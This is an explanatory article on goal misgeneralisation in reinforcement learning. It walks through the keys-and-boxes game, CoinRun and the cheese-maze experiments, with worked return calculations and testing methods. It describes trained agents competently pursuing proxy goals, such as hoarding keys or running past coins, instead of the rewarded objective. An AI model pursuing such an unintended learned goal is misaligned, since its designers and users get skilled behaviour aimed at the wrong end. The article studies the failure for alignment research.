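# Spurious correlations between rewards and environment features: the agent that collects keys instead of opening boxes

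## The agent that collects keys, and the terms needed to describe it

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure of machine learning in which a trained system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal that its designer did not intend. One of the simplest examples is a maze game with keys and locked boxes. The designer rewards a program only for opening boxes, and each box uses up one key. The training mazes contain many boxes and few keys, while the test mazes contain many keys and few boxes. A program that had learned to open boxes would collect the keys it needed and head for the boxes. The trained program may instead keep collecting keys long after it has any use for them.

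The example comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program (the agent) tries actions and an algorithm adjusts it so that actions followed by reward become more frequent. The game rewards the agent for opening boxes, which is what its designer wants. This differs from specification gaming, where an agent scores highly on a badly written reward function while doing something its designer did not want.

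### The game and the prediction

Matthew Barnett proposed the game in September 2019 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research. A few days earlier, the researcher Evan Hubinger had called for an experiment in which an agent's abilities would carry over to a new environment but its objective would not. Barnett called the boxes "chests", and the environment is now known as Keys and Chests.

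The agent moves on a grid with walls, and its task is to open as many boxes as it can in an episode, which is one play of the game from start to finish. It picks up a key automatically by stepping onto it, and it can carry any number of keys. Any key opens any box. When the agent steps onto a box while carrying a key, the box opens, the key and the box disappear, and the agent receives a reward. Without a key, the agent can walk across the box's tile and nothing happens. Later researchers kept these rules and specified the numbers. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), for instance, uses a maze of 13 by 13 cells with at most ten keys and gives a reward of +1 for each opened box.

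Barnett expected the imbalance between keys and boxes in training to favour collecting keys for their own sake, although the rules do not. Boxes are so common in training that an agent hardly needs to look for them, because it will nearly always run into one on the way to the next key. Keys are scarce, so the agent that finds them fastest opens the most boxes. Barnett therefore hoped that training would instil the simple objective of collecting as many keys as possible. Short training episodes would help, because the keys would almost never run out and leave the agent with only boxes to seek. When the test reverses the ratio, an agent with this objective spends its time on keys and earns little or nothing.

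Barnett compared the agent with humans. Calories were scarce where humans evolved, and craving them helped humans reproduce. Many people now have plenty of food but still crave calories, sometimes so much that it harms their ability to reproduce.

An agent that opens few boxes in the test might simply be unable to navigate the maze. To rule that out, Barnett proposed testing it in a maze that is much larger than any in training and full of keys. An agent that finds its way around this maze and collects many keys has clearly kept its skill. But the number of keys alone is weak evidence of its objective, because an agent trying to open boxes has to collect keys too. Barnett therefore suggested comparing the trained agent with two hand-written agents, one with the best possible policy for collecting keys and one with the best possible policy for opening boxes. If the trained agent behaves more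 like the key collector, it has learned the wrong objective. Barnett gave no quantitative measure of similarity.

*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) first reported the experiment two years later. After training in mazes with two boxes for every key, the agent did go out of its way to collect surplus keys in mazes with two keys for every box.

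### Two comments on the proposal

Nevan Wichers replied to Barnett that the failure should be more likely if the agent sees only part of the maze, such as the 5 by 5 patch of tiles around it. An agent that sees the whole maze can fairly easily discover the best policy, which is to walk to the nearest key and then to the nearest box. That policy still earns full reward when keys become plentiful. An agent with a limited view has to explore and needs some memory of where it has been. It picks up any key it sees, and opens any box it sees while holding a key.

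If the training mazes always place a box within sight of the route from one key to the next, the agent will have used its first key by the time it reaches a second, so a habit of taking every visible key does not reduce its reward. In the test, the same habit leads it to keep collecting keys. Wichers still expected the agent to open a box it happened to see on the way. This predicted failure is milder than Barnett's, because the agent stops searching for boxes but does not ignore them. By this reasoning, the failure should be hard to produce in the 2025 version of the game, because the agent there receives the entire maze as input.

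Barnett had proposed the game as a way to produce a misaligned "mesa-optimiser", a trained network that itself runs a search, comparing possible actions by how well they serve an objective of its own. Vlad Mikulik doubted that key collecting would be sufficient evidence of such a search if the agent's policy was very simple. For example, in an open grid without walls, which Mikulik thought might be enough for a first attempt, an agent could collect keys well by always stepping towards the nearest one, without comparing alternative plans.

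Mikulik wanted someone to build the demonstration anyway, because researchers would then "have a concrete agent to disagree about". Another commenter asked why the internal search mattered, since the risk arises whenever an agent's abilities carry over to a new environment and its objective does not. Mikulik answered that the demonstration would be exciting enough without internal search. Later researchers have mostly agreed. In the 2022 version of their paper, Koch and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it.

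### The terms, applied to the game

A *policy* is the learned rule an agent uses to choose actions from what it observes. In the experiments on this game, a neural network computes the policy, and training changes the network's internal numbers. The *reward function* assigns a number to each event. Here it gives 1 for opening a box and 0 for everything else, including picking up a key. Formally, it is a function R(s, a, s′) of the state before an action, the action, and the state that follows.

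The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode. Training methods often discount later rewards, so that with r_t for the reward at step t and a discount factor γ a little below 1, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

A box adds less to this sum if the agent opens it later, so a detour for a useless key lowers the return even if the agent eventually opens every box.

Each generated layout, with its walls, keys and boxes, is a *level*. The *training distribution* describes which levels occur in training and how often, and the *test distribution* does the same for testing. In the keys game, the rules and the reward function are the same in both, and only the ratio of keys to boxes changes. Researchers call this kind of change a *distribution shift*.

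The *intended goal* is what the designer wants and rewards, which here is opening boxes. A *proxy* is another goal whose pursuit also earns high reward in training, which here is collecting keys. Some proxies match the intended goal perfectly in training. In another game that Koch and colleagues used, the training levels always have a coin at the right-hand end, so running to the end earns exactly the same reward as running to the coin. Collecting keys is a looser proxy, because an agent that picked up keys and never touched a box would earn nothing even in training. Koch and colleagues therefore describe their agent's learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting boxes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* represents the proxy as a second reward function that gives reward for both keys and boxes.

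A *spurious correlation* is a link between a feature and reward that holds in training but fails or changes elsewhere. The link between keys and reward is spurious even though keys open boxes in both training and the test, because one more key doesn't always lead to one more open box. When there are more boxes than keys, nearly every key soon leads to reward, but when there are more keys than boxes, the surplus keys add no reward. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) retells the case with "boxes" in place of chests and lists it under "spurious correlations between rewards and environmental features".

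*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. For example, an agent might navigate a large, unfamiliar maze and collect every key but leave boxes unopened. A *capability failure* occurs when the agent acts incompetently in the new conditions, for example by getting stuck in a corner of the larger maze. Both agents get a low return, so the return alone is not enough to tell the two failures apart.

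These definitions depend on what it means for a network to have a goal. Koch and colleagues borrow the "intentional stance" from philosophy, under which a system has a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict its behaviour. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also look only at behaviour and do not require the network to represent its goal or desire to pursue it. However, they add the condition that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the test setting. They provisionally take this to mean that the agent could become good at the task with little further training, compared with learning it from scratch.

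The extra condition changes how some cases are classified. An agent might be expert at reaching keys but unable to learn to find its way to a distant box without extensive retraining. This is goal misgeneralisation under Koch and colleagues' definition, because the agent pursues keys skilfully, whereas Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure.

Mikulik drew the same distinction before Barnett, in a short note, *2-D Robustness* (2019). Researchers usually treat robustness as a single quantity, the degree to which a system keeps working in new conditions, but Mikulik proposed two axes, one for capabilities and one for alignment with the training objective. On this view, more robust capabilities can be bad, since a thoroughly confused system may do less harm than one that competently pursues the wrong goal.

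Readers of the note asked whether the two axes are really distinct. Any behaviour can be described as perfectly pursuing some goal, if the goal is odd enough, so one could redescribe every capability failure as a failure of the objective. One reply gave the example of robots that plan their movements by search. Such a robot may do badly on a new task because the search problem is too hard for its algorithm, even though its designers wrote the objective in by hand. One could describe that robot as pursuing a different goal, but this would be unhelpful. The distinction is therefore clear in typical cases and less clear in the cases between them.

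### From "objective robustness failure" to "goal misgeneralisation"

The idea is older than its present name. Koch and colleagues trace public discussion of related worries to 2016, and they note that Leike and colleagues wrote in 2018 of a "reward-result gap" between what designers optimise a model for and what it appears to be optimising. In 2019 *Risks from Learned Optimization*, by Hubinger, Mikulik and others, introduced the word "mesa-optimiser" and popularised "inner alignment", the problem of making a learned objective match the training objective. Some people soon applied the second term only to networks that run an internal search, while others applied it to any agent whose abilities carry over to new conditions but whose objective does not.

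Hubinger tried to separate the two senses in November 2020 and named the wider one "objective robustness". Koch and colleagues followed this usage when they published their experiments in June 2021, calling their finding an "objective robustness failure". Rohin Shah, first author of *Goal Misgeneralization*, then suggested the term "goal misgeneralization" to them. They adopted it in the 2022 version of their paper, partly to avoid confusion with faulty reward functions and partly so that the field would not have two names for one phenomenon.

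The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the newer term, for a model that draws incorrect general lessons from its training data. It pairs the term with "goal misspecification", in which the goal that a developer or user gives the model is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. The proxy in that definition is a goal that a person wrote down, whereas the proxy in the keys game is a goal that the agent acquired in training, even though the reward function gave no reward for collecting keys.

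## Working out when collecting keys pays as well as opening boxes

Reinforcement learning favours a policy over another by how much more return the policy earns. Whether an agent learns to open boxes or collect keys therefore depends partly on how much return it loses by putting keys first. When keys are scarce, it may lose very little.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Each move to an object takes 2 steps, including the agent's first move. Each opened box gives a reward of 1. The *alternating policy* takes a key, opens a box, and repeats. The *keys-first policy* takes every key in the level before opening any box.

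In a level with 2 keys and 4 boxes, the alternating policy opens boxes at steps 4 and 8. The keys-first policy takes keys at steps 2 and 4 and opens boxes at steps 6 and 8. Both policies open two boxes, the most that two keys allow, so collecting keys first only delays the first box by 2 steps.

In a level with 4 keys and 2 boxes, the alternating policy again opens boxes at steps 4 and 8. The keys-first policy spends its first 8 steps on keys and opens the boxes at steps 10 and 12.

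With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a box opened at step t adds 0.9ᵗ to the return. The returns in the level with 2 keys are

alternating: 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ = 0.6561 + 0.4305 = 1.0866

keys-first: 0.9⁶ + 0.9⁸ = 0.5314 + 0.4305 = 0.9619

so the keys-first policy loses about 11%. In the level with 4 keys its return is 0.9¹⁰ + 0.9¹² = 0.6311, a loss of about 42%. The table adds two milder discounts and a time limit.

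| | 2 keys, 4 boxes | 4 keys, 2 boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from taking keys first, γ = 0.999 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Loss from taking keys first, γ = 0.99 | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Loss from taking keys first, γ = 0.9 | 11% | 42% |
| Boxes opened in 9 steps, alternating | 2 | 2 |
| Boxes opened in 9 steps, keys-first | 2 | 0 |

At a discount factor of 0.999, each step of delay reduces the value of a box's reward by about 0.1%. The agent then has little incentive in training to prefer the alternating policy, but the keys-first policy also loses little reward when keys become plentiful. At 0.9, the keys-first policy loses much more in the test, but it already loses 11% in training, so training is more likely to remove it.

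A time limit can hurt the keys-first policy more than either discount does. If episodes end after 9 steps and rewards are not discounted, the policy loses no reward in the level with 2 keys but loses all of it in the level with 4. The harm therefore depends on the discount and the time limit as well as on the ratio of keys to boxes.

### The same sums in the real games

Langosco, Koch and colleagues list a discount factor of 0.999 in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the later version of the paper that first reported the keys experiment. They note that collecting all the keys first does not increase the agent's total reward and would lower its discounted return. The worked example suggests that this reduction is slight if the agent still opens every box. The loss grows with longer walks, reaching about 2.5% in the level with 4 keys when objects are 10 steps apart.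 At this discount factor, most of the lost return must come from boxes that the agent never opens.

In the version of the game used in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, an episode ends after 128 steps, or earlier if the agent has opened every box the level has keys for. The test levels have 10 keys and 3 boxes. An agent that collects every key first makes 13 trips, one to each key and box, so it runs out of time only if the trips average nearly 10 steps or more. In a 13-by-13 maze, the limit should seldom matter for an agent that walks efficiently and goes to the boxes once it has all the keys.

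The layout matters too, because taking several keys in a row is sometimes the best way to open boxes. Suppose two keys lie side by side, and two boxes lie side by side 6 steps away along the same two rows. An agent that reaches a key at step 2 and then alternates between keys and boxes opens boxes at steps 8 and 21, because it has to walk back for the second key. An agent that takes both keys first opens boxes at steps 9 and 10. With γ = 0.9, its discounted return is about 36% higher. The 2025 paper says more generally that a brief detour for several keys can be optimal if it speeds up the later boxes enough. Its training levels, with 3 keys and 10 boxes, therefore separate the two goals a little, and the paper calls them only "approximately" free of such separation.

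Researchers have not agreed on how large a loss must be before it counts as goal misgeneralisation. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues formally define goal-directedness but not low reward, which their definition of goal misgeneralisation also requires. This omission matters in the keys game, where the same behaviour loses 0.5% at one discount and 42% at another. The 2025 paper measures performance by *regret*, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the policy's return. This quantifies the loss, but researchers still have to decide how much regret counts as goal misgeneralisation.

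### Two conditions for learning the wrong goal

Langosco and colleagues suggest two prerequisites for goal misgeneralisation:

1. The training environment is varied enough to teach the agent robust skills.
2. Some proxy correlates with the intended goal in training but comes apart from it in the test, where the correlation is much weaker or even negative.

The keys game meets both conditions. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 generated levels, so an agent could not succeed by memorising one route. Agents learn to navigate from this variety, but it does not distinguish the goal of collecting keys from the goal of opening boxes, because every training level has twice as many boxes as keys.

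The worked example with a limit of 9 steps shows how the correlation can turn negative. The agent has time for four moves. In the level with 2 keys, it can open at most one box for each key it picks up, so more keys always allow more reward. In the level with 4 keys, the maximum number of boxes it can open rises to 2 with the second key, then falls to 1 with the third and 0 with the fourth, because each extra key uses up a move that the agent needed for a box.

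Langosco and colleagues argue that both conditions are necessary. Without varied training, an agent tends to memorise action sequences that work in the training levels and fail elsewhere, which is a capability failure. For the second condition, they assume that the agent earned high reward in training, so whatever goal it seems to pursue must have been correlated with reward there. If that goal were also correlated with reward in the test, the agent would do well and there would be no failure to explain.

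An agent can meet both conditions and still learn the intended goal. In the level with 2 keys, the alternating policy earns at least as much as the keys-first policy at every discount. Which policy an agent learns depends largely on its inductive bias, the tendency of the network and training method to produce some of the solutions that fit the training data more often than others.

Langosco and colleagues also call the conditions weak, because most tasks satisfy them. Almost every real problem needs varied training, and complex environments contain many proxies. Checking the conditions can therefore show that goal misgeneralisation is possible in a given task, but gives little indication of how likely it is.

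### In what sense the correlation is spurious

The second condition is that the correlation is spurious, meaning here that it fails outside training. The word has a narrower meaning in statistics. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, starts from the textbook definition, in which two variables appear to be related only because of coincidence or an outside variable that affects them both. A common way to tell a causal link from a spurious one is to change one variable and see whether the other changes.

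In the coin game, the link between reward and the wall at the right-hand end is spurious by this test. If the designer moves the coin away from the wall, the reward moves with it, and the agent gets nothing for reaching the wall.

Adding a key to a level with 2 keys and 4 boxes lets the agent open a third box, so the extra key is a real cause of extra reward. In general, an agent that has picked up k keys in a level with c boxes can open at most min(k, c) boxes, the smaller of the two numbers. This limit applies in both training and the test, but k can exceed c only in the test.

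The link between keys and reward in the training levels is therefore not spurious by the statistical definition, but machine learning researchers mostly use the word in other ways. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) examined how 287 papers explain what is wrong with a spurious correlation. Only 12 papers (4%) relied on causation. The most common explanation, found in 126 papers (44%), was that the correlation does not generalise to new data. The next, found in 104 papers (36%), was that the feature is irrelevant to the task. Less common explanations were that the correlation could cause harm or that a human would not use it. A paper could be counted under more than one explanation.

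The link between keys and reward is causal, since keys open the boxes, but it is unstable. It is therefore spurious in the sense that it fails to generalise, but not in the sense that it is irrelevant. Bell and Wang give an example with the opposite pattern, in which the height of the tides and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon. Neither causes the other, but a model could usefully predict one from the other because the link is stable.

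Bell and Wang also criticise the generalisation sense of "spurious", because no correlation holds under every possible distribution of data. A researcher who calls a correlation spurious should therefore say where it ought to hold, and few do. In the keys game, the link between keys and reward still holds when the game changes from 2 keys and 4 boxes to 3 keys and 4 boxes, but it breaks when there are 4 keys and 2 boxes, so it is spurious relative to a test with more keys than boxes.

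The distinction affects what a remedy has to do. Langosco and colleagues suggest that an agent might generalise better if it learned the true cause of its reward by relying on relationships that stay the same across varied environments. An agent in the coin game could then learn to disregard the wall, but an agent in the keys game needs keys to open boxes, so it has to learn when another key stops being useful.

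### Treating a means as an end

Langosco and colleagues classify collecting keys as an *instrumental goal*, one that is useful only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent can do if it values such a means for its own sake. The paper concerns reward functions that mistakenly reward the means. The reward function in the keys game does not make that mistake, but the paper's small mathematical example helps explain why surplus keys are a problem.

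The example has three states. The agent waits in a common state, which gives no reward, until it gets a chance to move to an instrumental state. The instrumental state gives a reward of −1 per step, and from there the agent can move to a terminal state that gives a large reward M. It then returns to the common state. The best policy is to move on whenever possible, and the worst is to stay in the instrumental state forever, earning −1 at every step.

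Suppose M is 100 and the chance to leave the common state comes on average once in 100 steps. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose a faulty reward function gives 5 per step for staying in the instrumental state. Under this function, completing the cycle earns 105 in 102 steps, or only about 1.03 per step. An agent that maximises the faulty reward will therefore stay in the instrumental state, which is the worst policy by the true reward.

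Marklund and colleagues attribute this result to two features of the environment. The agent cannot reach the rewarding state often, and it can stay in, or keep returning to, a state that is useful only as a step towards it. Levels with many keys and few boxes have something like both features. An agent that values keys for their own sake soon runs out of them when they are scarce and has only boxes left, but it can go on collecting them for much longer when they are plentiful. The parallel is loose, since keys do run out eventually, but it suggests why it can be hard to tell whether an agent values keys or only uses them if keys are scarce in training.

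### Several goals that fit the same behaviour

The difference is hidden because more than one reward function can fit the agent's behaviour in training. The same problem arises in *inverse reinforcement learning*, in which an observer tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Researchers call a reward function *unidentifiable* if other reward functions also fit the behaviour.

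Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate two kinds of unidentifiability. *Representational* unidentifiability remains however much behaviour the observer sees. Multiplying every reward by 10, or adding the same amount to the reward of every state, does not change which policies are best, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A reward function that gives every state the same reward is also consistent with any behaviour. Amin and Singh regard representational unidentifiability as mostly harmless, since rescaled rewards express the same incentives in different units.

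*Experimental* unidentifiability arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour somewhere, but not in the environments that the observer has seen. Amin and Singh give the example of an agent that always takes a shortest path to a square x. In the original maze, the observer cannot tell whether only x gives reward, or whether a square y gives a smaller reward too and the agent passes through y whenever this does not lengthen its path to x. By moving the walls, the observer can discover that y is rewarding, and that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4.

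New environments can therefore remove experimental unidentifiability. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any environment on a fixed set of d states needs only on the order of log(d/ε) experiments to recover the reward function to within ε, apart from differences of representation. They also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10 by 10 grid, where the best square gave a reward of 10. The best single-maze method still had an error of more than 5.

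Langosco and colleagues apply this idea to reinforcement learning. They argue that goal misgeneralisation can arise when the situations that separate an agent's apparent goal from the intended one occur only during testing.

The 2025 paper suggests modelling the proxy as a reward function that gives 1 − η for each key and η for each box, with η between 0 and 1. Take η = 0.6, so that a key gives 0.4 and a box gives 0.6, and let the episode end when no more boxes can be opened. In the worked example's level with 2 keys and 4 boxes, the agent can collect two keys and open two boxes in any case. Because rewards are discounted, it should take the more valuable object first whenever it can, so the alternating policy is best. The same policy is best when only boxes give reward, so no amount of training in this level could separate the two goals.

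In the level with 4 keys and 2 boxes, collecting keys and opening boxes call for different behavior. Opening the second box ends the episode, so an agent with the proxy goal does best to open one box and collect the three remaining keys before opening the second. It opens boxes at steps 4 and 12 instead of 4 and 8, which reduces its discounted true reward by about 0.2% at a discount factor of 0.999 and about 14% at 0.9.

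If η is below 0.5, a key is worth more than a box, and the keys-first policy becomes the best way to pursue the proxy. The level with 2 keys separates this proxy from the intended goal, but at a discount factor of 0.999 the difference is only 0.1% of the return, so the two goals are hard to distinguish in practice.

An agent in training has one advantage over the observer in inverse reinforcement learning, because it receives the rewards themselves. Langosco and colleagues say that the training data in their coin and maze games do not determine which feature earns the reward. They do not say this of the keys game, where an agent picks up many keys and receives no reward when it does. But the training algorithm also reinforces actions that come before a reward, and when keys are scarce, the agent usually opens a box after picking up a key. It can therefore acquire a strong tendency to pick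 up keys even though its experience shows that they give no reward.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) state the general problem as a formal result. The paper is mainly about training an AI system to report honestly what it knows, but the result covers any goal. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. They call the second goal *substantially divergent* if, under some other distribution, every policy that is optimal for it performs very badly on the first.

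Friedl and colleagues then consider a training method that may produce any agent that acts optimally in training. If the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and a substantially divergent one, the method may produce an agent that misgeneralises, because an agent that pursues the divergent goal everywhere also acts optimally in training.

The result shows only that such an agent may emerge. It assumes that the training method has no bias among agents that do equally well, whereas real methods have inductive biases that could favour the intended goal or the wrong one. The coin game fits the result's conditions well, because the two goals require the same actions in every training level and very different actions when the coin is elsewhere. The keys game fits them less well. With η = 0.6, the ambiguity in the worked example is exact, but the loss at a discount factor of 0.999 is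 0.2%, which is hardly a substantial divergence. With η below 0.5, the loss in the test is larger, but the ambiguity is only approximate, so the result does not apply.

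## Testing a trained agent where the proxy and the reward come apart

Since an agent's behaviour in training may reveal little about its goal, a tester needs *distinguishing levels*, in which pursuing the proxy earns less reward than pursuing the intended goal. In the keys game, these are mostly levels with more keys than boxes. Langosco and colleagues ran tests of this kind in four games, and their method comes down to five steps:

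1. Name a proxy that the agent may have learned, such as collecting keys.
2. Train the agent on levels in which the proxy and the reward go together.
3. Build test levels in which they come apart, changing as little else as possible.
4. Run the agent in the test levels without any further training.
5. Check that the agent has kept its skills, since an incompetent agent would also earn a low return.

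Testing starts with a guess about which proxy the agent has learned, and several guesses may fit the same result. In the coin game, an agent that runs to the right-hand end of every level may be heading right or heading for the tall wall there. Langosco and colleagues note such alternatives, but they need only one plausible proxy that explains the behaviour to show that the failure exists. Predicting what the agent will do in other levels requires ruling out more of the alternatives.

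In the third step, a level can seem to distinguish the proxy from the reward when it doesn't. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* gives the example of a level with many surplus keys that all lie on the shortest route through the boxes, so collecting every key takes no extra steps. In other levels, walls cut the agent off from the rewarding object, so every policy earns zero. A tester should remove such levels or count them separately, because an agent's return there doesn't indicate its goal.

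The fourth step matters because the test levels give the intended reward. An agent that kept training in them would start to learn that surplus keys bring no reward, and the tester would no longer be measuring what the original training produced. Researchers call a test without further training *zero-shot*.

### The games and the training

Langosco and colleagues adapted their games from OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* (2019), a set of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. OpenAI released it to measure how quickly agents learn skills that generalise. The agent receives the game as an image, and the network in these experiments has no memory of earlier images.

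The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method in reinforcement learning. The network outputs a policy (the actor) and an estimate of the return still to come (the critic). After each batch of play, PPO makes an action more likely if it led to more return than the critic had estimated, and less likely if it led to less. It also limits how far a single update can change the policy.

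Langosco and colleagues trained each agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, an average of 2,000 steps per level, except where they state otherwise. One run took about 30 hours on a single graphics processor. They repeated the training with several random seeds, which set the network's initial weights among other things, and report that the agents behaved consistently across seeds.

### What the agent did with surplus keys

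The keys game is a version of Heist, one of the Procgen mazes. The training levels had two boxes for every key, and the test levels had two keys for every box. In the test levels, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last box, although it needed only half of them.

The top right corner of the image shows the keys that the agent is carrying. Occasionally the agent also spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these displayed keys, leaving one or more boxes unopened. An agent that collected keys only to open boxes would have had no reason to do this, because it was already carrying keys. The mistake is therefore some evidence that the agent was pursuing the proxy, but it is also an error of perception, since the agent treated part of the display as an object in the maze.

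The agent probably rarely saw a long row of displayed keys in training, because it could use most keys soon after finding them. If so, the test changed how the screen looked as well as the ratio of keys to boxes. A tester could not simply hide the display, because an agent without memory needs it to detect whether it is carrying a key.

The evidence from this game consists of that description and a graph showing that average return is much lower in the test levels than in the training levels. Langosco and colleagues did not report how many keys the agent took or how many boxes it left closed. Barnett had suggested comparing such an agent with hand-written key-collecting and box-opening agents, but they did not do this.

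The difference in return is hard to interpret without knowing the best possible return in each set of levels. Suppose a training level has 4 keys and 8 boxes, so the agent can open 4 boxes. In a test level with 4 keys and 2 boxes, it can open only 2, so even a perfect agent would earn half as much. Langosco and colleagues give the ratio of keys to boxes but not the number of each, so some of the difference might come from the levels rather than the agent.

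A tester can avoid this problem by dividing the agent's return by the best possible return in the same level. The best return serves as the reference value that, according to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, the formal definition of goal misgeneralisation lacks. Calculating it requires comparing the orders in which the agent could visit keys and boxes, because the order affects how much each reward is discounted. For a level with 3 keys and 10 boxes, the 2025 rebuild of the game checks 21,600 possible orders.

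Counting the unopened boxes would also help to show whether the agent collects every key and then opens every box, or stops looking for boxes altogether. Collecting every key first lowers the return only slightly at a discount factor of 0.999, so if the test levels allowed as many openings as the training levels, a large fall in return would mean that the agent often left boxes closed. In some episodes it did so because it was chasing the inventory display, but the published results do not show how much of the fall came from those episodes.

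### A coin that moves

CoinRun allows a cleaner test because the coin is the only object that gives a reward. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode. The coin is at the right end of the level during training, but the test levels place it at a random spot that the agent can reach.

In the test, Langosco and colleagues' agent generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It could still play the game, dealing competently with the enemies and obstacles along the way. It also collected some coins, and a tester needs to know how many it picked up by accident.

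Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent would touch an invisible coin, which gives a baseline for an agent that ignores the coin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent takes the visible coin in 35 of 100 test levels and would touch an invisible coin in 25. Then seeing the coin accounts for about 10 of the 35. Without the baseline, a tester might conclude that the agent pursued the coin in all 35.

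Even when the coin had always been at the right-hand end in training, the agent missed it slightly less often than an agent that could not see it would have. The coin therefore seems to have somewhat influenced the agent's path, and saying that the agent had learned nothing about coins would be an exaggeration.

Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000 of 100,000, greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. These tests were no longer zero-shot, because the agents had trained on similar levels.

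The result is encouraging for prevention, but *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* points out that Langosco and colleagues tested no share of distinguishing levels between 0% and 2%. It reports that agents in its own games could still fail when such levels were present but rare. The result also gives testers a reason to check the training levels. If a generator occasionally produces distinguishing levels, the agent may pass the test because of them, and the same agent trained without them might fail.

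The results for different shares count two kinds of failure. In a goal failure, the agent misses the coin and reaches the end of the level. In a capability failure, it dies or gets stuck. Langosco and colleagues measured goal failures in the test levels but capability failures in the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. The capability measurement shows whether the agent can play the game it was trained on, but not how often it dies or gets stuck after the coin has moved. A tester should therefore record all three outcomes (coin, end of level, neither) in the test levels.

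### Cheese outside its usual corner

The two maze experiments use an agent drawn as a mouse. In the first, the mouse got a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was in the top right corner of every training maze. When Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in a random place in the test, the mouse went to the corner instead of the cheese.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the cheese at a random place within a region around the corner, and varied the size of this region from 1 to 16. Agents trained with a larger region found the cheese more often in mazes where it could be anywhere. However, agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large, which Langosco and colleagues found somewhat surprising. When the region is larger than a single square, the corner no longer gives the exact position of the cheese, so an agent has to look for it at the end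 of its route, but heading for the corner is still a good way to start.

A later study of one of the same networks shows this mixture of habits. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tested an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They used about 5,000 mazes with a *decision square*, a point where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of them. In the others it mostly went to the corner, though it sometimes reached neither.

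The agent reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so always predicting that it would was right equally often. Mini and colleagues fitted a statistical model to predict the agent's choice from three distances: the straight-line distance from the corner to the cheese, the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese, and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The model's predictions were right 82.4% of the time in mazes they had not used to fit it. The agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close by, and the straight-line distance from the decision square still helped to predict its choice after they had allowed for the number of steps.

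Although the agent is a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, it went to the cheese in most of these mazes. A summary such as "it has learned to go to the corner" would be wrong about most of its choices. A set of mazes with more distant cheese would probably have produced more trips to the corner, so a single failure rate is of limited use unless the tester also reports where the objects were.

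One way to measure the effect of the cheese's position is to move only the cheese and keep the walls and starting point fixed. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* does this with 122 cheese positions in a single maze and maps the agent's return at each. The map shows how far from the usual corner the agent can still find the cheese, which an average over random mazes would not show.

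### A yellow line, a yellow gem and a red line

In the second maze experiment, the rewarding object was a yellow diagonal line placed at random during training, so the agent could not rely on position to find it. Each test maze instead contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. Langosco and colleagues found that it chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. They excluded cases where the agent could reach the gem only by passing through the red line. They also note that the agent sometimes got stuck in a corner.

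Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward fits "reach yellow things" and "reach lines" equally well. The agent has misgeneralised only if the designer wanted it to reach lines. The tester has to establish the designer's intended goal before the test, or else describe the outcome as a preference rather than a failure.

With 102 trials, a 95% confidence interval for the agent's rate runs from about 82% to 94%. The interval accounts for chance in the choice of mazes, but not for problems with what the agent could see. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found such a problem in the game, which they report in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 before passing it to the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the line disappeared from the smaller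 image in about half of them, and the gem in only about a fifth.

An agent that goes to a visible gem when it can't see the line has not chosen colour over shape. As a rough correction, suppose that the line was invisible in half the trials and that the agent took the gem in all of those. To reach the published 89% overall, it would need to have taken the gem in about 78% of the remaining trials. This would still be a clear preference, but a weaker one than 89%.

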